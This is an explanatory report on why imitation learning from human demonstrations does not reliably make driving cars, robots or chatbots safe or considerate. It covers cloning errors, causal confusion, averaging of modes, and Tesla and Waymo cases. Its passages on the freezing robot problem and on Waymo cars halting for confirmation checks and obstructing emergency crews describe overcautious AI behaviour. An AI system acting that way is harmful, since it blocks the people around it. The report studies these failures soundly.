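# Why imitating human demonstrations does not reliably make AI safe or considerate around people

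## What learning from human demonstrations involves

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to act using recordings of someone else acting. Engineers use it for cars, robot arms and chatbots, which often share a road, a kitchen or a conversation with people. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) traces its appeal to the premise that people can often demonstrate a behaviour that they could not program. That premise does not establish whether a machine trained on the behaviour of careful, polite people will be careful and polite itself.

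### The basic terms

When a self-driving car approaches a zebra crossing, the agent is the car's software. The state is the situation at one moment as the agent can observe it, such as the car's speed and a pedestrian two metres from the kerb. An action is something the agent can do next, such as braking. A policy is a function that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. With a pedestrian that close, for example, a policy might give braking a probability of 90%. A demonstration is a recording of what a person did in each state, such as a log of one commuter's drive to work that pairs camera images with pedal and steering positions. Researchers call the recorded person the expert, regardless of skill.

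A reward function represents an agent's goals by scoring states and actions. One for driving might give minus 1 for each second of delay and minus 1,000 for hitting someone. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function because it trains a policy by trial and error to obtain more reward, whereas imitation can start without one.

The most direct form of imitation is behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrations as a set of questions with answers attached. For each recorded state *s*, the right answer is the action *a* that the expert took. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise

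Σ log π(a | s), summed over every recorded pair (s, a),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, give the same objective for any policy that outputs probabilities; a policy that outputs a single action needs a slightly different formula, which penalises its distance from the expert's action.

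The logarithm heavily penalizes a policy for giving a low probability to something the expert did. Suppose the driving log holds ten near-identical approaches to the crossing, and the driver braked in eight of them and held speed in the other two. Using natural logarithms, a policy that brakes 80% of the time scores −5.0, one that brakes 50% of the time scores −6.9, and one that brakes 99% of the time scores −9.3. The policy that matches the expert's own frequencies gets the best possible score. The pedestrian might well prefer the car that brakes 99% of the time, but the score doesn't include the effect on the pedestrian.

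Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, usually assuming that the expert acted well as measured by that function. It then trains a policy to maximise the inferred reward. A third approach, adversarial imitation, trains the policy alongside a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. Training continues until the policy visits the same states and takes the same actions about as often as the expert does.

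### From a van to language models

The best-known early example is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its first version learned from computer-generated pictures of roads, although people often remember it as having learned by watching a driver. Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* describes training the network on 1,200 of these pictures, each paired with the correct steering direction. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already hoped to train the network on a human driver's steering, but he saw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

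*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) reports that the van's network learned to steer from about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had not met in training. A competent driver stays near the centre, so the recording contained no examples of how to recover when the network occasionally strayed. Pomerleau used software to create those examples by shifting each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and correcting the steering direction to match. This works because the correct steering for an off-centre van can be calculated from geometry, which is much less help in deciding how to respond to a cyclist the van has just startled.

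Robot makers now use demonstrations on a far larger scale. Gao and colleagues survey models such as π0, which learn to produce short sequences of robot movements from demonstrated ones. They also describe a visual model, first trained on videos of people, that let robots learn each new task from 20 demonstrations.

Self-driving cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, combine imitation with other training and safety checks, so their behaviour does not show what imitation alone would produce. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes how Waymo fine-tunes one component on its own driving data and adds very large-scale simulation and reinforcement learning. According to Waymo (2026), a separate onboard layer then checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law.

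The largest systems trained by imitation are language models. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both early stages of training rely mostly on imitation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it does the same with a smaller set of example answers. Both stages use the objective above, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and training maximises the sum of log π over the tokens the writers chose. Reinforcement learning from people's judgments usually comes later and starts from the model that imitation produced.

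### Why copy people at all

The alternative to learning from demonstrations is to write down what one wants, which is hard for behaviour around other people. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot chef in the shared kitchen of a student dormitory. The robot should clean up straight after cooking, leave some milk if others may need it, and keep allergens away from a student with a severe allergy. These expectations are hard to turn into a reward function. For example, the right amount of milk to leave may be different on a Sunday, when the shops close early. A rule that sets a fixed amount will be wrong on some days, and the students would struggle to say in advance which days those are.

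Writing a reward function is hard partly because some goals are hard to measure. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can compute how far a cup is from the shelf but needs other evidence to tell whether the cup is clean, and a reward function protects only what it measures. A demonstration avoids this problem. Gao and colleagues give the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup, which most people can show but few could specify. Good manners seem to be a similar skill.

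Recordings are also plentiful, or at least quick to make. The internet holds more written conversation than anyone could read, and Pomerleau needed one driver for five minutes. Imitation can be useful even to people who can design rewards. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison of learning methods on eight robot manipulation tasks, in which policies that learned from human demonstrations solved tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not.

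### Safe and considerate

In this report, an agent is safe if it rarely causes physical or other serious harm to the people involved, and considerate if it gives weight to their interests and expectations while it pursues its own task. An agent can have either quality without the other. A car that never moves while a pedestrian is nearby is safe by this definition, but it is inconsiderate to the people in the bus and ambulance it blocks. A driver who stops and waves a child across without checking the next lane is considerate but not safe.

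In a crowded enough scene, a robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops. Roboticists call this extreme caution the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, a 2024 paper on the problem, argues that it begins well before a full stop, as when an autonomous car creeps across an intersection. The paper also argues that a robot that merges too quickly into foot traffic has the same fault, because both robots fail to match the pace of the people around them.

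A large-scale example occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections where the traffic lights had gone out, and other drivers had to swerve around them. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes the company as saying that a car will occasionally request a confirmation check to make "the safest choice". Waymo says its cars got through 7,000 dark signals successfully. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead lights, and a blackout that size would probably have jammed the city without any robotaxis. Still, a car that waits for confirmation in the middle of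 an intersection obstructs other drivers, even though the check is meant to make it safer.

A CNN investigation, summarised in Maxwell (2026), *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, shows the same split between safety and consideration. Waymo's data show that its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. But CNN documented hundreds of alleged incidents, and city leaders in Austin complained that the cars had obstructed emergency crews, including those responding to a mass shooting. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Some of them, such as failures to yield to pedestrians, count against safety as well as consideration, but a fleet can evidently have a good injury record and still obstruct emergency crews.

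An agent can be more or less considerate, and consideration for one person can make things worse for another. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated world in which an AI agent, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit. Each step loses 1 point, and Alice loses 20 if anyone walks on her flowers. An agent that gives Alice's losses no weight takes the short cut through her garden, which is rude but physically harms nobody. If the agent gives her losses the same weight as its own, it walks around the garden. If it gives them ten times as much weight as its own, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and Bob has to take the long way too.

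### The crossing game

On real streets, it is hard to see which part of a person's behaviour matters. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a game that reduces a street crossing to speed and timing. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that cross at a right angle. At each moment a player can accelerate, decelerate or hold the current speed, but cannot swerve, wave or sound a horn. Both players can see where the other is.

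| | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the crossing point at the start | 15 m | 30 m |
| Speed at the start | 1.5 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Top speed | 3 m/s | 6 m/s |
| Acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Braking | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Score after a collision | −150 | −100 |

These are the balanced starting conditions. Other rounds give one side a slight advantage by moving the pedestrian's start by 1 metre and the vehicle's by 2, or by changing the pedestrian's starting speed by 0.3 metres per second and the vehicle's by 0.6.

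Each player starts with 50 points and loses 50/3 points (about 17) for every second spent accelerating or braking, until those 50 are gone. The first player to pass gains 50 points. If the players collide, they instead get the scores in the last row of the table.

From the balanced start, two players who never touch their controls both reach the crossing point after exactly ten seconds and collide. If both accelerate to top speed at once, they collide sooner. The vehicle's figures are all double the pedestrian's, so identical tactics bring the two to the same spot at about the same time, and one player has to act differently to avoid a collision. If the vehicle accelerates for one second, up to its top speed, while the pedestrian walks on steadily, the vehicle is clear after about six seconds with 83 points. The pedestrian, still some way short of the road, keeps 50. As long as nobody crashes,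 the two scores add up to 150 minus the points the players lose by changing speed. The players therefore do best together if they settle early who goes first and lose few points doing so, though each would rather go first.

The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between 96 adults. Pay depended on how the players' total scores ranked, so they had some reason to care about beating the others as well as about scoring points. In the terms above, the positions and speeds are the state, the three speed choices are the actions, and each recorded round is a demonstration. The scoring rule is a reward function, though perhaps not exactly the one the players were trying to maximize.

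The game also illustrates two ways of testing a policy. An open-loop test compares single actions with a recording. In Yang and colleagues' version, a language model took over one player partway through a recorded round and chose that player's speed for two seconds, while the other player moved exactly as in the original. They kept the test to two seconds because a replay grows less realistic the longer it runs, since a recorded pedestrian can't react to what the car does. In a closed-loop test, each action affects what happens next. For theirs, 24 new participants played whole rounds live against trained policies and could slow down, speed up or hesitate in response.

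## Choosing whose behaviour to record, and what the record leaves out

Before training an imitator, its builder has to choose whose behaviour to record and which sensors to use. A car company might log its own test drivers, all of its customers, or only the customers who drive well by some measure. The policy can copy only the habits of the drivers chosen. It also misses any information they used that the sensors don't record. For example, a driver may know that the school at the end of the road lets out at three, but cameras and pedal sensors don't capture that knowledge.

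### What the driver knew

Suppose that pedestrians at a zebra crossing nod half of the approaching cars through, and that the camera's resolution is too low to record the nod. The recorded driver holds speed after a nod and brakes otherwise. In the log, the same state is followed by each action half the time, so a cloned policy holds speed half the time, whether or not the pedestrian nodded. It therefore makes two mistakes that the driver never made. In a quarter of approaches it drives at someone who expects it to stop, and in another quarter it brakes for someone who has nodded it through.

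A policy that remembers its own recent actions can fail in a stranger way. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series from everything before it. Its simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

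A model trained on these recordings makes a good spectator. It can't guess which box the expert will choose, but once the expert opens box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. The trouble starts when the model has to choose. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random. It then draws the same inference from its own choice and becomes certain of a prize, although the real chance is 50%:

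P(prize | the expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(the model opens box 1)) = 1/2

The "do" marks an action that the agent chose without access to the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues call the error of treating such an action as evidence of that fact a self-delusion. Every recorded car that held its speed ten metres from the zebra crossing had received a nod. If the policy happens to hold its speed there, it treats that speed as evidence of a nod and becomes less likely to brake at five metres.

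Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each other arm 10% of the time. If an imitator treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them, one pull of arm 3 multiplies its odds that arm 3 is the best, against any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A pull that pays nothing should cut those odds to a third (0.25/0.75). Pulling arm 3 and losing therefore doubles the imitator's odds that arm 3 is the best.

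In one of the three published runs, the imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, as expected from a bad arm. Another run settled on a different wrong arm, and the third found the best one. When the imitator learned only from the payouts and not from its own pulls, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm. Three runs per method are only an illustration, but the arithmetic does not depend on them.

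More recordings of the same kind don't help, because they all come from people who knew the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of events. Their remedy requires an expert who knows the hidden fact to be present during training. The agent acts, the expert says what he or she would have done at that point, and the agent learns from the answer. Existing recordings, such as driving logs, can't provide these answers. For recordings alone, Ortega and colleagues leave the problem open and say only that the builder must supply assumptions about what is missing.

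The effect is negligible where the hidden fact can be inferred from the observations. If a pedestrian who has nodded also stands visibly still, the camera footage is enough even without the nod. Better sensors are therefore an obvious solution, but they introduce another problem.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car whose camera sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many video frames, so the light in one frame predicts braking in the next, and a policy trained to imitate the driver can score well on the recordings by braking only when the light is on. But on the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never starts braking. With the dashboard covered, the policy has to learn to brake when there is a pedestrian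 in view.

The hidden-context problem is closely related. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as the cause of both the braking and the light.

The brake light is a thought experiment. For their tests, de Haan and colleagues used two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, and added the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The policy given this number predicted demonstrations it had not trained on more accurately than the policy without it, but played Pong worse. An expert's next action is usually the same as the last one, so a policy can predict most recorded actions by repeating the previous one.

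Wang and colleagues compared two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that had the same design, except that one also received the car's recent positions. That policy predicted recorded driving better, so it would have scored higher on an open-loop test. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with a wide spread in both).

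For their own fix, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then tried different subsets in the game and kept those that earned the most reward. This search needed only tens of trial games on the two control tasks, but such trial and error is less attractive with a real car and real pedestrians.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a similar failure in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The demonstrations came from a program given the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so the results don't depend on careless human drivers. They trained a policy to drive from a camera image, the car's speed and a direction such as "turn left". The policy learned from up to 100 hours of driving in one town, and they tested it there and in another town,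 each with familiar and unfamiliar weather. A run succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a collision.

| Empty streets | Success, 10 hours of data | Success, 100 hours | Out of time, 10 hours | Out of time, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New town, familiar weather | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town, new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

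In the bottom row, ten times as much data made the policy far worse, mostly because the car stopped and failed to start again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays stationary the next moment, because it is waiting at a red light or behind another car. The policy learns to associate zero speed with zero throttle, so once the car has stopped for any reason, the zero speed reading leads the policy to keep it stopped.

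To weaken that link, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which pushes it to use visual cues such as a clear road ahead. With 10 hours of data, this raised the success rate in the new town and new weather from 66% to 90%, though some cars still got stuck.

The table's figures are uncertain because they are averages of three runs, and changing only the random starting point of training could change the results a great deal. More data helped slightly in the new town when the weather was familiar. Still, the experiment shows that more demonstrations *can* make an imitator worse, so collecting more of the same may not solve the problem.

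Both papers are old and their networks are tiny beside current ones, but the problem persists, at least in robotics. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". Their robots use a large pretrained model, and a human operator takes over when it goes wrong. A small add-on network learns the correction, which is the operator's action minus the large model's.

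Guo and colleagues removed the large model's planned action from the add-on's inputs. An add-on that sees this action can cancel it by copying it with a minus sign, and then has to learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers. On a real task, plugging a connector into a socket, their method raised the success rate from 10% to 53% with two hours of human data.

A rival diagnosis is that such failures come from covariate shift, in which the policy's own actions carry it into states unlike its training data. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to give the policy a hint about what mattered to the expert.

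Evidence about cars now on the road is much less direct. Fleet statistics and regulators' files record what a car did, but seldom which input caused it. They are more useful for the simpler question of whether the behaviour was worth copying.

### Copying bad habits

Even a policy that had all the context and attended to all the right causes would still copy what drivers do. A driver who lets a bus pull out may also be doing 55 in a 50 zone. Behavioural cloning weights each behaviour by how often it occurs, so a small breach that most drivers commit every day will be far better represented than an emergency stop. The builder can keep only the good driving, but then somebody has to decide what counts as good, and imitation was appealing largely because it avoided that decision.

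Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a deployed example. It steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads while a human driver watches and stays responsible. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing in support of European approval, describes a neural network whose learned behaviours "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". In the same filing, Tesla asks regulators to let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to fit in with the surrounding traffic.

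Tesla supports that request with 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which the car was over the detected speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove at or below the median speed of the traffic around it, and in 99.9% it was no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby. These figures are good evidence that the car fits in with other speeding cars, but because they compare it only with other vehicles, they provide little evidence about whether its speed was safe for someone on foot.

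The collision figures are more relevant to safety. Tesla reports 40–69% fewer major collisions under FSD, depending on the type of road, and 48–59% fewer minor ones, than when people drove Teslas themselves with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It also reports that its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collisions caused by the system's performance.

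Tesla describes the results as observational associations rather than causal estimates, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on and the fleet comparison can't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation was. If people prefer to drive themselves in heavy rain or through roadworks, FSD will look safer than it is.

A human was also supervising throughout, so Tesla's figures describe the car and driver together. The main collision figures come from North America, and RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that first approved FSD in Europe, says the American and European versions are not comparable. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, wrote to the US regulator that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics". The differences Tesla reports are large and may well reflect a real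 benefit, but these data are not enough to determine its size.

In 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (PE25012), that covers about 2.9 million cars. It started from 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The two most common complaints were that cars ran red lights and moved into oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, a car entered an intersection against a red light.

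NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) shows that complaints alone had risen from 44 to 62 by December 2025. In January Tesla (2026) asked for more time to answer because a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, many of which will have nothing to do with violations. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported in April that the agency and the company had met several times about the violations. A different FSD investigation, into poor visibility, has advanced to the stage that typically precedes a recall.

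A separate NHTSA file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), concerns speeding near schools. It covers about 1,000 of Tesla's driverless Robotaxis, not the supervised system in customers' cars. A petitioner sent three links to video footage in September 2026, and NHTSA opened a review on October 9. The file lists no crashes. In mid-October, Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that the agency had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

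NHTSA does not say in its documents that the system learned this behaviour by imitating people, and some of the reports suggest other causes. Several red-light incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action, so the problem there seems more like a local fault than a general habit. Imitation also seems an unlikely reason for using the oncoming lane, since few human drivers do so habitually. Some of the speeding may have another cause too, as Claims Journal reported that a Belgian safety group had found that the supervised system often misreads speed limits.

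A self-driving car sometimes breaks traffic law because of a setting. According to Just Auto, American Tesla owners can choose among five driving modes, from Sloth to Mad Max, and the faster ones exceed the speed limit. Tesla's 2022 recall of cars that rolled through stop signs also concerned an option that owners had switched on, so the recall is not evidence that the cars copied human habits.

InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* summarises Business Insider's interviews with 17 current and former workers on Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system. Managers allegedly told some of the data labellers to disregard signs that forbid U-turns or right turns on red. One former worker understood the aim as a car that would "drive like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules". If the account is accurate, somebody at Tesla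 deliberately put the way people drive ahead of the written rules.

### Custom or the written rule

European governments now face the same choice about speed. FSD in Europe has had a Speed Offset setting, which let the driver tell the car to exceed the limit by as much as 50%. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, urged member states to reject that function and one other. The Swedish Transport Administration also wanted the offset removed, warning in a statement quoted by GoAuto (2026) that systematic speeding by automated systems "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". Estonia and Denmark, however, have approved FSD and say that the driver remains responsible for the car's speed.

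In November 2026 RDW approved a compromise, requested by Tesla, that cut the maximum offset from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), adds that the offset returns to zero each time the car starts and that the other speed functions are off by default. Germany had made its support conditional on the lower cap and a new name, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Ten member states have approved it. A vote on EU-wide approval may take place on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), and Tesla needs 15 of the 27 states, with 65% of the population.

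There is a good case for following custom. Other drivers plan around what cars usually do, and a car that sticks to 50 when everyone else is doing 58 encourages tailgating and overtaking. Much of considerate driving isn't covered by law, such as how large a gap to leave for someone who is trying to merge and looks nervous. Recordings of decent drivers may be the best source for this.

One reason to follow the written speed limit rather than copy other drivers is that the median speed on a road reflects the preferences of the people driving on it, and a child walking to school has no part in setting it. Often the limit exists because drivers left to themselves go too fast. It is also easier for outsiders to check a written limit, and for a government to change it, than to do the same with a habit spread across the weights of a neural network. A fleet that always matches the traffic also helps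 keep the traffic at that speed.

For speed, obeying the legal limit seems better than copying drivers, because the limit is easy to state and mostly protects people other than the drivers in a hurry. Merging and yielding often have no rule precise enough to obey. A builder can therefore have the car learn from drivers how to leave room for others, but cap its speed at the limit, whatever the recordings contain. The car would then sometimes be the slowest on the road, which would annoy the drivers behind it.

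## Fitting a policy when people do different things

Faced with the same pedestrian, one careful driver can speed up to clear the crossing early, while another slows down to let the pedestrian go first. Behaviour is multimodal when people choose among several distinct good actions in the same recorded state, and each of those actions is a mode. Drivers may differ because of something the sensors missed, such as a nod, or out of habit. Either way, the builder has to fit one policy to recordings of both actions.

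### The average of two safe choices

Many policies output a single number for an action, such as a target speed. Training then usually minimises squared error, which is the square of the gap between that number and the expert's. Suppose the policy outputs *c* in a state *s* where the recorded action *a* varies. The expected error is lowest where its slope is zero:

d/dc E[(a − c)² | s] = 2(c − E[a | s]) = 0, so c = E[a | s].

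Squared-error training returns E[a | s], the average of the actions that people took in state s. Bishop (1994) warned in *Mixture Density Networks* that the average of several correct answers need not be correct.

The crossing game shows how badly this can go. The numbers are invented for illustration and ignore the fraction of a second that a speed change takes. At the balanced start, the vehicle is 30 metres from the crossing point and the pedestrian is 15 metres from it. The pedestrian keeps walking at 1.5 m/s. Half the drivers speed up to 4.5 m/s and half slow to 1.5 m/s.

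| Policy's speed | Vehicle reaches the crossing point after | Pedestrian at that moment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m/s | 6.7 s | 5 m short of it | 4.5 |
| 1.5 m/s | 20 s | long since across | 4.5 |
| 3 m/s (the average) | 10 s | exactly on it | 2.25 |

Moving at the average of the two safe speeds causes a collision, yet that average has half the error of either safe speed. Letting the policy output a bell curve of speeds doesn't solve the problem, because the curve still peaks at the average, 3 m/s.

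*Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on cloning for self-driving, notes that a finite network may settle on one mode instead of the average. The paper treats this as a failure too, because its goal is to reproduce the full range of good strategies. It would be less of a problem for the pedestrian if the car always slowed down, since that is at least safe.

Averaging can also be fairly harmless. *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues, 2021) trained a planner on recordings of a person following other cars. The planner showed an "averaging effect", keeping the driver's main pattern but losing the small, quick corrections. However, the researchers had removed every lane change from the data, so the planner never had to choose between staying in its lane and leaving it.

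### Keeping the choices apart

Bishop's remedy was a network that outputs a mixture of several bell curves, each with its own weight *w*, centre μ and width σ:

p(a | s) = Σₖ wₖ(s) N(a; μₖ(s), σₖ²(s)).

In the example, two narrow curves are enough, one at 4.5 m/s and one at 1.5 m/s, each with a weight of one half. The policy picks a curve according to the weights and draws a speed from it, so it almost never drives at 3 m/s. Bishop tested this on a simulated robot arm that can reach the same point with its elbow bent either way. The mixture network typically missed by 0.005, about a tenth of the ordinary network's 0.058.

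A simpler approach divides the range of each action into bins and has the policy choose a bin. This can fail when an action has several parts. Suppose half the drivers brake and steer straight, while the other half hold their speed and steer around the pedestrian. A policy that chooses pedal and steering bins independently will hold its speed and steer straight a quarter of the time, which none of the drivers did.

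*Behavior Transformers* (2022) avoids this by grouping whole actions into *k* clusters. The policy picks a cluster, then adds a learned offset to the cluster's centre to make the action precise. According to *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024), too few clusters can merge several modes, and too many can split a single mode. Merging modes brings back the averaging problem, because the offset is an average. Yang and colleagues used a similar design for the small policies that played the crossing game live. Their network first predicts whether to accelerate, brake or hold, then a target speed for that choice.

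Diffusion policies use a method from image generators that doesn't require dividing actions into bins. During training, the builder adds random noise to a recorded action, and a network learns to predict that noise from the state and the noisy action. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until an action is left.

Training still minimises a squared error, but the network now learns to predict the average noise for the noisy action it receives. If the speed is 4 m/s when denoising is nearly finished, almost all the recorded actions that could have produced it were 4.5 m/s, so the next step moves it towards 4.5 rather than 3. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) applied this method to robots. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that robot policies increasingly use such generative models to handle varied demonstrations.

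*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these methods in a simulated kitchen. It used 566 demonstrations from people controlling a robot arm in virtual reality. Each person did four tasks, such as opening the microwave, in one of 25 sequences. All the policies below used the same type of network.

| Method | Runs that completed four tasks |
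|---|---|
| Squared error | 69% |
| Separate bins for each part of the action | 34% |
| Clusters plus an offset | 34% |
| Diffusion | 77% |
| Diffusion, keeping the likeliest of several samples | 89% |
| Human demonstrations | 98% |

Diffusion did best, but squared error came second and did twice as well as either kind of binning. If averaging were the main problem in this kitchen, squared error should have done much worse. Diffusion is also slow. With a smaller network, it produced 16 actions per second, compared with 666 for squared error.

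### How often recordings really conflict

Diffusion's advantage may have little to do with keeping different choices separate. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared squared-error policies with flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, on 28 robot benchmarks. When both used the same networks, they performed about equally well on most tasks. The remaining gaps were on tasks that need high precision, such as inserting one part into another.

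In another test, Pan and colleagues drew 64 actions from the flow policy in each state and used their mean. If the policy had been choosing between distinct modes, averaging should have made it fail again. Success hardly changed, falling from 97% to 95% on a block-pushing task and from 80% to 76% on hanging up a tool. They attribute the advantage of flow policies to the combination of refining an action in several steps and adding noise during training. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, add that diffusion can limit accumulating errors even when the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

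Varied behaviour may still explain part of the flow policy's advantage. When Pan and colleagues collected new data from an expert that always acted the same way, the policy's lead shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. They also show that a policy trained with squared error does choose an action between the two when the data contain two behaviours in the same state. They think this seldom happened in their benchmarks because robot observations have many dimensions and there were few demonstrations, so two people rarely take conflicting actions in nearly identical situations.

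In the crossing game, by contrast, the state is little more than two positions and two speeds. The nine starting conditions were equally common, so 384 of the 3,456 recorded rounds began from exactly the same balanced start. Real traffic has more detail, but drivers also meet the same few situations again and again, so averaging is probably a bigger risk in traffic than for a robot at a workbench.

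### Giving the policy an intention

Another remedy is to give the policy an intention to follow. In the example, the recorded speeds no longer conflict once the policy has the intention "let the pedestrian go first". Recordings rarely include intentions, so *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to supply them. The model received eight recordings at a time and wrote a first-person phrase about what set each one apart. One phrase, for a block-sorting task, was "I alternate between picking a red block and a blue block."

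A diffusion policy then learned to predict actions from the state and the phrase, and a second network learned to produce new intentions from recent images. When it runs, the policy samples an intention, keeps it for a set number of steps and then samples another. A designer can also provide the first intention in words.

Trivedi and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. One layout is a ring, where the cooks block each other unless they go around in the same direction. Adding intentions raised the average reward from 113 to 121 in the ring, from 116 to 152 in a cramped kitchen, and from 216 to 228 in a layout that gives each cook different advantages. Also giving the policy its partner's intention raised the reward further, to 129, in the ring, where coordination matters most, but didn't help in the other two layouts.

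The partner in these games was a model trained on other human recordings, so the results do not show how well the policy would work with a person. The phrases are guesses made from video and may not match what the players were thinking. On a separate robot task, a policy given random vectors instead of phrases still beat the plain diffusion policy, so some of the benefit may come from having any signal to stick to, even a meaningless one.

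### What a perfect fit still gets wrong

A policy that has learned the right probabilities can still switch plans partway through. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their diffusion models learn which actions people take at a single moment, but not how actions at different moments are related. The crossing game runs at 20 steps per second. Near the start, a policy might draw "accelerate" at one step and "brake" at the next, because the vehicle's speed has hardly changed and barely indicates which plan it was following. The pedestrian can't tell what the vehicle will do, and three seconds of constant speed changes would use up all 50 points the vehicle starts with.

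The solution is to make the policy commit, either by drawing a short sequence of actions at once (an action chunk) or by keeping one intention for a while. Trivedi and colleagues warn that updating the intention too often can make behaviour unstable. The rule-based opponent that Yang and colleagues used in some games decides only once, when both players are close to the crossing point, whether to rush through or yield. They designed it this way so that it would not confuse people by hesitating.

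A faithful clone repeats each habit about as often as it occurs in the demonstrations, including the habits of a rude minority. In the kitchen data, people turned on the bottom burner first in 10% of demonstrations, and one of the diffusion policies did so in 7% of its runs. If 10% of recorded drivers cut in front of pedestrians, a faithful clone will do so at about one crossing in ten.

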